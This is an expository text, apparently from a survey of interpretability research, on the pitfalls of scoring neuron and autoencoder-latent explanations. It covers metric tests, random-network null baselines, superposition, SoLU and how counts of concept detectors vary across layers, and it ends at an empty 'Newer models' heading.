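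The "pets" neuron from the earlier example fires on two dogs and a cat but not on the three other animals. The correct label, "pet", has a precision and recall of 1. The label "animal" also has a recall of 1, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, but its precision is only 0.5. The label "dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67. A label that is too broad can therefore get perfect recall, and one that is too narrow can get perfect precision.

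Many studies check explanations by showing people only the inputs that activate a neuron most, which measures recall alone. The explanation "deception" would then get a perfect score for a neuron that fires only on insurance fraud.

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for such faults and applied them to 18 metrics. Both start from a neuron's correct concept and a list of the inputs that contain it. The *missing labels test* randomly deletes about half the entries to imitate a label that is too narrow. The *extra labels test* adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound metric should give either altered list a lower score than the original. To pass, a metric's score had to drop noticeably for more than 90 percent of neurons, both in real networks and in simulations of ideal neurons.

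The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score dropped:

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | no |
| Correlation, half of the inputs chosen for high activation | 88% | 60% | no |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 99.9% | yes |
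| IoU | 94% | 99.8% | yes |

Three other metrics passed: the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve (which combines precision and recall over all thresholds).

The difference in mean activation is a neuron's average activity on inputs with the concept minus its average on the rest. Suppose a neuron's activity is 1 on dogs and 0 on everything else, and one input in 1,000 shows a dog. If the list of inputs with the concept loses half of the dogs, the average on the listed inputs is still 1, and the average on the others rises only to 0.0005. The score therefore falls only from 1 to 0.9995, although the list now covers just half of the inputs the neuron responds to. Oikarinen and colleagues did not test the class selectivity index, but it uses the same two averages and falls only from 1 to 0.999 in this example.

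Rarity explains most of the failures. When a concept was present in more than 10 percent of inputs, every metric except recall passed the simulated extra labels test. Rarity matters particularly for sparse autoencoder latents, because training pushes them to be active on very few inputs.

The failure of the sampled correlation affects OpenAI's explanation scores because OpenAI calculated its correlation on a mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts, as in the fifth row of the table. The formula works on a fair sample of inputs, but choosing half the inputs for their high activation makes the score behave more like recall.

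Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also evaluated the metrics on neurons with a known function, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They scored how well each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. Correlation over all inputs scored highest, at 0.88, but correlation over the mixed sample scored only 0.66.

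### Errors behind high scores

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues measured how much this matters for GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They randomly sampled 300 explanations that scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for passages where the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the explanation.

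Average precision was 0.64, which means the neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the examples that fitted their explanations. Average recall was 0.50, which means about half of the passages that activated the neurons did not fit the explanations. The neuron for "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday", and the neuron for "four-digit years" fired in a sentence about revamping a website. The explanations still had an average F1 score of 0.56, against 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons.

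Among these 300 explanations, the original score had a correlation of only -0.1 with the F1 score, so a developer can't find the reliable explanations by raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9. A score of 0.9 may still be better than one of 0.2, because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

Huang and colleagues explain how a poor explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". The description has a precision of 0.5 if both years are equally common in the test. But the original score used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Only an excerpt with "2001" could expose the mistake. If a share $p$ of all excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

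$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With $p$ at one in 1,000, the error goes unnoticed 99.5 percent of the time.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a concept was specific to the neurons labelled with it. They trained a simple linear readout on the 16 neurons whose explanations were closest to a given concept, and it detected the concept with an F1 score of 0.73. A readout of 16 random neurons from a single layer reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by their labels added little. They also replaced a neuron's activation with its value on a different input, in prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron represented the year, the model's answer should have changed to match, but they found little or no such effect.

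A wider choice of text can change the explanation altogether. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a neuron (here, one dimension of the final output) in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to something different in each of three datasets. Within any one dataset, it seemed to represent a single, simple concept. Barez and colleagues, by contrast, expect a concept to stay recognisable across the contexts in which it appears. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common text collections being narrow slices of all possible sentences. The same illusion arises with linear combinations of activations, so studying directions in activation space instead of single neurons doesn't avoid it.

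### Several descriptions for one neuron

One response is to give each neuron several descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) groups the texts that strongly activate a neuron into five clusters and describes each cluster separately. The descriptions for one GPT-2 XL neuron, which OpenAI had marked as possibly having only one meaning, included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an".

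Giving a neuron more descriptions also raises the chance that one will match by luck. PRISM's main score is the probability that a neuron is more active on text written to fit a description than on ordinary text, so 0.5 is chance. The best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, while OpenAI's single descriptions scored 0.64. But when the researchers shuffled descriptions among neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The average over all five was 0.65 with the right neurons and 0.52 with shuffled ones. PRISM's descriptions are clearly better than chance, but most of the gap between 0.85 and 0.64 comes from picking the best of five. This type of score also failed the missing labels test, so it can't properly penalise a description that covers only one of a neuron's meanings.

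*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary by neuron. A language model drafts a broad explanation and splits it into separate conditions. The method then groups similar conditions and rewrites each description several times to raise its correlation with the neuron's real activity. Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 groups in the studied layers of Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models. Rewriting raised the average correlations by about 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66.

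These averages cover only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which Liu and colleagues selected, so they don't describe typical neurons. The number of groups can also exceed the number of unrelated concepts. One Llama neuron received three descriptions: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution, and towns anywhere in the world. These could be three meanings or one meaning at three levels of detail.

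*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits neurons in image models according to which earlier neurons activate them. The method assumes that if dogs and violins both activate a neuron, they do so through different neurons in the previous layer. For each image region that strongly activates the neuron, it multiplies each incoming activation by its weight to get that input's contribution, then clusters the regions by their contributions. Each cluster becomes a subunit with its own share of the neuron's weights. The subunits add up exactly to the original neuron, so the network's output stays the same, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates it. Because the method clusters only a neuron's strongest activations, it can miss concepts that activate the neuron weakly.

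*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that one latent can still cover several unrelated concepts, and proposes looking at the inputs on which a chosen group of latents are all active. If a concept corresponds to such a set of inputs, a count made by checking latents one at a time can miss it.

### What an average over flawed scores supports

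Crowd workers have provided some of the best evidence on how good typical explanations are. For *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues picked 100 random neurons from one layer of each of two image classifiers. They asked workers to mark which pictures fitted the explanations from five methods. They chose the most informative pictures and corrected for that choice, so they could estimate the correlation between a neuron's activation and whether a picture fits the explanation over a whole collection, including pictures that barely activated the neuron.

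The average correlation was between 0.12 and 0.19, depending on the method. Even a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in a neuron's activity. Workers made mistakes on about 13 percent of labels, which probably lowered the figures, but an automatic scorer gave the same methods averages of only 0.10 to 0.30. Since the neurons were a random sample and the metric had passed both tests, these averages support the claim that short explanations captured little of what a typical neuron in the two layers did.

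Averages can also show which of two explanation methods is better. The same method came first in both networks, whether people or the automatic scorer did the judging. Even a biased score can support this comparison if the methods explain the same neurons on the same inputs and the bias affects them equally. If every explanation's score is 0.2 too high, the difference between the two methods' averages is still correct. But the share of explanations scoring above 0.8 is too large, because it includes those with a true quality between 0.6 and 0.8.

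Comparing different kinds of unit is riskier, because a metric's bias can depend on how often a unit is active. Paulo and colleagues found that latents scored higher than neurons. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports the opposite, with average scores of 0.85 and 0.71 for neurons in two language models and 0.57 and 0.54 for latents in two others. The models and the scoring rules both differed, so these averages can't show which kind of unit is easier to explain.

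## Comparing the count with rotated and random networks

A high count of concept detectors may reflect what a network has learned, but it may also come from the structure of the data, or from chance matches between neurons and a long list of labels. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by repeating the count on an altered network. If an alteration removes some property and the count stays the same, the count is not evidence of that property.

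### Rotating the axes of AlexNet

Bau and colleagues tried a change that mixes the neurons' activations but keeps everything the network has learned. They used the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The layer has 256 neurons, so its output at one position in a picture is a list of 256 activations, or a point in a space with 256 axes. A rotation turns the axes and leaves the points where they are, so each point gets 256 new coordinates, each a mix of all the old ones.

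Two neurons are enough to see the effect. Suppose one fires only on dogs, with activation $a_1$, and the other fires only on sky, with activation $a_2$. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units:

$$r_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The unit $r_1$ fires on both dogs and sky, so neither label fits it well, while $r_2$ still fires only on dogs. No unit now detects only sky, but the rotation loses no information, because $(r_1 - r_2)/\sqrt 2$ gives back $a_2$. The same holds for 256 neurons. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output for picture $x$, $g$ is the rest of the network and $Q$ is the rotation, the rotated layer outputs $r = Qf(x)$. Giving $g$ the input $Q^T r$ undoes the rotation, so the network gives exactly the same answer for every picture.

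If concepts lie along most directions in the space, a random rotation should replace one set of detectors with another of about the same size. Bau and colleagues treated this as the default assumption because earlier work had found no difference between single neurons and random combinations of neurons. If training instead lines concepts up with neurons, rotation should reduce the count. The random rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80 percent, and smaller rotations reduced it less.

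The neurons of this layer are therefore special directions, and labelling them makes more sense than labelling random mixtures of them. The count is also independent of what the network can do, since two networks that give identical answers can differ fivefold in their number of unique detectors. A developer who found 80 percent fewer "weapon" detectors in a new model could not infer that it was worse at recognising weapons.

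*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why neurons might be special. A function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes before that step would change the result. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Other parts of a transformer, such as the *residual stream* (the running total to which every layer adds its output), have no such step. The residual stream's axes could be rotated freely if the surrounding weights compensated, so there is little reason to expect one of its dimensions to have a meaning of its own.

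The rotation keeps everything the layer learned in training, so a comparison with a randomly weighted network is needed to show how much of a count depends on training.

### Autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper they revised in 2026, ran this comparison for sparse autoencoder latents. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of the models:

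| Version | Weights in the layers | Vectors that represent the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Random layers | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
| Everything random | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Untrained | As they were before training began | As they were before training began |
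| Noise control | Trained | Fresh noise each time a token appears |

Llama 3.1 70B then wrote explanations for 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder, and Heap and colleagues scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped, and only the noise control stayed near chance. Detection scoring gave similar results, as did autoencoders trained on ten times as much text, which Heap and colleagues tested on two of the smaller models. The randomised versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

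A random network still turns the same token into the same vector every time, so a latent can learn to pick that vector out. In the untrained version of the largest model, one latent's strongest examples all contained the word "trainers", with meanings that included tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. The noise control breaks the link between a token and its vector, which is why its latents are so hard to explain.

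Some labels from random networks sound much more sophisticated than the latents they describe. One latent in a fully randomised model was active on the token "Stark" in its three strongest examples, which mentioned the city of Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions and the superhero Tony Stark. Its label was "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A developer searching the labels for signs of power-seeking might well flag this latent, although the network had learned nothing.

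Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the trained models from the random ones. For each latent, they took the examples that activated it most and calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$, the spread is the *entropy*:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, entropy tended to be lower and did not rise across layers.

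High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer. The trained models stood out because some of their latents had both high entropy and good explanations. In the randomised models, explanations generally got worse as a latent's activity spread over more tokens. A report on a trained model would therefore be more informative if it counted the well-explained latents that respond to many different tokens, in both that model and a random one.

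Two other studies found clearer differences. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) shuffled the weights of a one-layer language model. Many of the shuffled model's latents responded to single tokens, such as "file" or "nature", but the researchers could not make sense of the rest. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the data alone would. They judged this by inspecting latents, but Heap and colleagues write that the explanation scores also separated the trained model from the shuffled one, which fits their own results for small models.

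The other exception, which Heap and colleagues cite, comes from chess. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because many of its concepts are rare and tied to particular words. A latent can detect "serendipitous" in a random network because the word is in the input. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces, depends on the relative positions of several pieces, so a network has to compute it.

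Deception is probably closer to the knight fork than to "serendipitous". A random network can have a latent for the word "lie", but whether a sentence is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes. Heap and colleagues scored latents, not neurons, so their results don't show how many labelled neurons a random language model would have.

### 1,197 chances of a lucky match

Network Dissection has a further problem in its list of 1,197 concepts. In the earlier example, each irrelevant concept had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the threshold, and about 11 percent of neurons got a label by luck. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the share rises to

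$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1197} \approx 0.70$$

In a layer of 256 neurons, about 179 would get a meaningless label. The true rate for Network Dissection is unknown. Concepts also overlap, so a neuron that matches "sky" by luck is more likely to match "blue" as well, and this makes the share of mislabelled neurons smaller than the formula suggests. But the calculation shows how a tiny error rate for each comparison can produce a large error in the total.

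The standard remedy is to make each comparison stricter. To keep the chance of any false label in the layer below 5 percent, a researcher can divide 0.05 by the number of comparisons (1,197 × 256, or about 306,000). Each comparison may then have at most a 1 in 6 million chance of passing by luck.

Neuroscientists learned this lesson in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same weakness, and that correcting for multiple comparisons is only part of the solution. The latent for "trainers" in an untrained network would pass even the strictest correction,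 because it would respond to the word on any new sample of text.

The paper therefore proposes testing a result against many random networks. A researcher makes $B$ networks with the same design and random weights, runs the whole analysis on each, and counts how many do at least as well as the trained network. If $T_{obs}$ is the trained network's result and $T_b$ is the result for random network $b$, then

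$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{obs}\}}{B + 1}$$

In the earlier example, 9 percent of a trained network's units were dog detectors, against 7 percent in a random network. Suppose 7 percent is the average of 100 random networks, and three of them reach 9 percent or more. Then $p$ is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. If training had made no difference, the trained network would rank this high only about 4 percent of the time. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction keeps $p$ from being zero. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference, which the researcher should report separately.

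*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to *probes*, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's activations. One set of probes used BERT's activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the 100 random networks. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

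The paper also tested whether Pythia-160M has a map of the world, using probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Much of the location information was already in the vectors that represent the tokens, which allowed a probe to account for about 45 percent of the variation in location. Passing these vectors through random layers lowered this to about 38 percent, while trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the difference between the trained and random networks was statistically clear.

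A result that fails the test may still be true in a weaker sense. According to the paper, the other layers of BERT do contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is in the token vectors and remains after random layers. Similarly, a unit that fires on "lie" detects that word even if random networks have similar units, but the developer can't claim that the model learned something about lying.

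Random weights are only one possible null baseline. The paper lists several others, and each removes something different:

| Null baseline | What it keeps | What a higher count in the trained network would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled concept labels | The network and its activations | The units match these concepts better than arbitrary ones |
| Random rotation | All the information in the layer | The neurons are special directions |
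| Random layers, trained token vectors | What the network knows about single tokens | The layers add something |
| Random weights throughout | The design of the network and the data | Training matters |
| Partly trained network | What the network learned early | Later training matters |

A rotation needs no retraining and takes very little computation. A comparison with random weights can take far more when the units are latents, since Heap and colleagues had to train a new autoencoder for every version and layer.

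The paper treats false positives from random networks as part of a wider problem and distinguishes four ways an interpretability result can fail. *Estimation error* means the result depends on the particular sample or random seed, or on a missing correction for multiple comparisons. *Misspecification* means even the best available explanation fits poorly, as when no short label captures much of what a neuron does. *Non-identifiability* means incompatible explanations fit equally well. For example, a neuron might match "horse" and "brown" equally well because nearly every horse in the collection is brown. *Mismatch* means the claim is about something other than what was measured, as when a probe's ability to read a concept is reported as evidence that the network computes it.

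More data and better statistics reduce estimation error, and null baselines catch many mismatches. According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deeper problem, because comparison with random networks can't show whether "horse" or "brown" is the right label. A researcher would need new evidence, such as pictures of white horses and brown dogs.

### More features than neurons

Null baselines show whether a count is too high. The count may also be too low, because a network that stores features as overlapping directions (superposition) can represent some features that no neuron matches.

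Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks for which they had chosen the features themselves. The network receives a list of features $x$, compresses it into a shorter list $h$, and tries to rebuild the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on the more important features. In one experiment, the network had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were often active, it stored only the two most important. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference between them.

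Suppose the five features point in evenly spaced directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, the readout $W^T h$ is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and -0.81 for the other two. Setting each entry of $b$ to -0.31 and applying ReLU turns the four wrong values into zero and leaves 0.69 for feature 1, so the network identifies the right feature.

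The scheme fails when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have a strength of 1, the readout is 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which lies between them. After the bias and ReLU, only feature 2 remains, even though it was inactive. But if each feature is independently active on one input in 1,000, features 1 and 3 are both active on only one in a million. The network can therefore represent three extra features with only rare mistakes.

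If the two stored numbers were neurons with one label each, a survey could label 100 percent of them and still miss at least three of the five features.

Bricken and colleagues found a likely case of this in their one-layer model. One of their latents responded to Hebrew text and raised the probability of Hebrew characters in the output. They found no Hebrew among the strongest examples for any of the model's 512 neurons, and the latent's correlation with the closest neuron was only 0.1. Someone who labelled all the neurons from those examples would have concluded that the model had no Hebrew detector.

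Their neurons were also generally hard to interpret. One responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When a researcher rated neurons and latents without knowing which were which, the median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. *Toy Models of Superposition* likewise describes neurons with a clear meaning as common in the early layers of one image classifier and apparently rare in large language models. The result of the rotation test on AlexNet may therefore not hold for language models.

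### Softmax linear units

If superposition hides features, one response is to design networks that have less of it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this at Anthropic by changing the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. The new function, SoLU, multiplies each input by its softmax, which is its share of the total after exponentiation:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

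Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that relies on one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over four neurons shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Training should therefore favour features that each have a dedicated neuron.

The researchers compared ordinary models with SoLU models at five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). They spent a minute or two on each of 60 random neurons per model, without knowing which type of model the neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 percent to about 60 percent. At 64 layers, the share was 33 percent without SoLU and 42 percent with it.

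With 60 neurons in each group, chance can easily produce a difference of 9 percentage points, so the result for the largest model is compatible with no effect. The gain of about 25 points in the smaller models is much harder to explain by chance, especially since it appeared at four different sizes.

On its own, SoLU made the models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, as one would expect if they had lost useful features. Elhage and colleagues restored the performance by adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. But rescaling also undoes much of the suppression. If a spread-out feature has shrunk to a quarter of its size and nothing else is active, LayerNorm makes it large again, and later layers can use it. The researchers measured interpretability before this step, when such features were still small.

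Elhage and colleagues checked one neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to it after LayerNorm than before. This was an informal check of a single neuron by someone who knew the hypothesis, but the result is what one would expect if the small activations carried other features. Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU made some features easier to see and others harder, and warned that it could create a false sense of understanding all of them.

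They later became more pessimistic about the measure itself because it covers only strong activations. If a design makes a neuron's strong activations consistent, the neuron can pass the test while its weak activations remain as mixed as before. The share of interpretable neurons can therefore rise without the network as a whole becoming easier to understand.

Anthropic eventually gave up on preventing superposition through model design. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not proof of superposition. They explain the result with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts the next token perfectly in A and has to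 guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because it gives the lower loss.

### Small circuits of neurons

More recent evidence is more favourable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for *circuits*, small sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on a task. Many researchers had assumed that finding circuits required sparse autoencoders because neurons would be too tangled. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B could be as small as circuits of autoencoder latents and work just as well.

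Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb and kept the highest. To test a circuit, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. If $m$ is the size of that preference, the circuit's *faithfulness* is

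$$\frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that all neurons are fixed. They also ran the reverse test, fixing the circuit and leaving the rest alone, which should remove the preference. About 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests.

Neurons looked worse in earlier studies partly because those studies measured the output of the feed-forward layer, after its weights had mixed the neurons together. The axes of that output have no special status, and circuits built from them were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons. As in the rotation test on AlexNet, the same layer looks far more orderly along the axes where the nonlinear function acts. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap between neurons and latents.

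Arora and colleagues then studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of the model. They found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect on the answer and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron's activity usually switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

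A circuit can be small even if its neurons each have more than one meaning. For example, a neuron could help with verb agreement in one sentence and respond to Korean text in another, as superposition would predict. The 23 neurons also show little about what is typical. They are less than a tenth of the 257, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense.

Even among those 23, the descriptions were imperfect. One neuron in the Dallas group had a description mainly about Houston, and one in the group for answering "Austin" was described as "words ending in 'un'". Searching the descriptions for "Dallas" or "Austin" could have missed both. Arora and colleagues found them because they looked for neurons that affected the answer and read the descriptions afterwards.

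## What trends across layers show

Researchers often count concept detectors layer by layer, because a single total doesn't show where in the network they are. These counts can appear to show simple patterns near the input and complex concepts near the output. A developer who finds ten of twelve deception labels in the last third of a model can conclude that the model's deception happens there only if the trend reflects the network more than the measuring method, and if the layer where a concept is easiest to detect also produces the behaviour.

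### Colours early, objects late

The best-known trend comes from the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Bau and colleagues ran their crowd-worker check on all five, counting a neuron as interpretable if workers accepted the description that a person had written for it. Zhou and colleagues later sorted these neurons by type of concept. The last row gives the share of them whose automatic label the workers also accepted:

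| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable to people | 57 (59%) | 126 (49%) | 247 (64%) | 258 (67%) | 194 (76%) |
| Colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Materials, parts and scenes | 0 | 6 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| Automatic label judged descriptive | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

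Colours account for 63 percent of the interpretable neurons in the first layer and 6 percent in the last, while objects rise from 4 to 59 percent. Textures change less steadily, making up 17 to 21 percent of all neurons in each of the first four layers and dropping to 9 percent only in the fifth. The choice between counts and shares also matters, because the number of object neurons falls from layer 4 to layer 5 while their share of the layer rises from 33 to 45 percent. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet, so the general trend is well supported for networks of this kind.

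It is much less clear that later layers are easier to interpret. In the first layer, 37 percent of 57 neurons is 21, or 22 percent of the layer. In the last layer, 71 percent of 194 neurons is 138, or 54 percent of the layer. The last layer therefore looks about two and a half times as interpretable as the first when judged by its automatic labels, but only 1.3 times when judged by people's own descriptions.

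The concept list explains part of this gap. Broden has 584 objects but only 47 textures and 11 colours, and Bau and colleagues write that these low-level concepts matched good descriptions for only a minority of first-layer neurons. A plain count of detectors is also more likely to miss colour detectors, because the IoU cut-off is so strict for large concepts. The list can also change the level of concept assigned to a neuron. Network Dissection labelled one fourth-layer neuron "crosswalk" where people had described "horizontal lines", and gave the texture label "chequered" to another that people had called "windows".

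The human baseline also varies across layers. When a second group of workers checked the human descriptions, they accepted 82 percent in the first layer and 91 percent in the last. Bau and colleagues suggest that people are better at recognising and agreeing on objects than shapes and textures.

Scores peak earlier in DINO, a newer image model. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested several of its layers on photographs of birds, using a consistency score, which measures how consistently a unit responds to a single concept, and an explanation score. Both were highest before the final layer. The model's own dimensions scored higher than sparse autoencoder latents on consistency but lower on explanation.

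### Explanation scores in language models

The early layers of GPT-2 XL look easiest to interpret. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) notes that OpenAI's explanation scores fell with depth. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) examined the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores, from 0.83 to 0.98, and found most of them in the first few of the model's 48 layers, with a spike in the second.

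A layer whose neurons have a low average score can still contain patterns that are easy to describe. The neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147. OpenAI also searched that layer for directions that were easy to explain, by repeatedly writing an explanation for a direction and then adjusting the direction to fit it. These directions averaged 0.718. Optimizing for high scores inflates that average, but the layer clearly contained patterns that GPT-4 could describe and that single neurons mostly didn't show.

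Choi and colleagues found a different trend in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again. The trend had the same shape with three different explainer models. In some layers, including 14 to 18, the scores had two peaks. If half of a layer's neurons score 0.3 and half score 0.7, the average of 0.5 describes none of them. The contrast with GPT-2 XL may be partly due to differences in the two studies' methods.

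### Silent neurons, token detectors and context neurons

Some layerwise statistics don't require explanations of individual neurons. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded only whether each neuron was on or off in OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text. In the second half of the network, almost every neuron activated at least once.

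Many of the early neurons that did activate were token detectors. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector only if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activations and it fired at least 95 percent of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. No layer covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together covered over 10,000, so different layers mostly detected different tokens.

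Their explanation is that early layers represent a limited set of word-level patterns, so some patterns can have their own neuron, while later layers represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts must be spread across neurons. The silent neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Whether or not they do, percentages depend on whether the denominator includes them, as with inactive latents. If 7,000 of a layer's 10,000 neurons are silent and 300 are token detectors, the detectors are 3 percent of all neurons or 10 percent of the active ones.

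The trend did not appear in the 350-million-parameter model, which had no silent neurons, apparently because of a small design difference. It applies LayerNorm after each block of the network, while the other models in the family apply it before.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) tested for over 100 features in seven Pythia models, using probes limited to one or a few neurons. The clearest single neurons were mostly in middle layers and responded to the context of a whole passage, such as French text or code in the language Go. One fired on the word "return" only in Go code.

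"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports features in early layers that are spread over several neurons. Three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. Their summed activity separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, though none of them could do this alone. This is compatible with Voita and colleagues' token detectors, since there are far more word pairs than words and a layer has too few neurons for each pair to have its own.

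One early Pythia neuron gives some reason to doubt the high explanation scores in GPT-2 XL's early layers. The neuron responded to a great variety of phrases, but 16 of its 20 strongest examples in 10 billion tokens came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". A label about German words could therefore score highly even though it leaves out the other phrases. Early layers may score higher partly because the scoring method relies on the strongest excerpts.

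### Newer models

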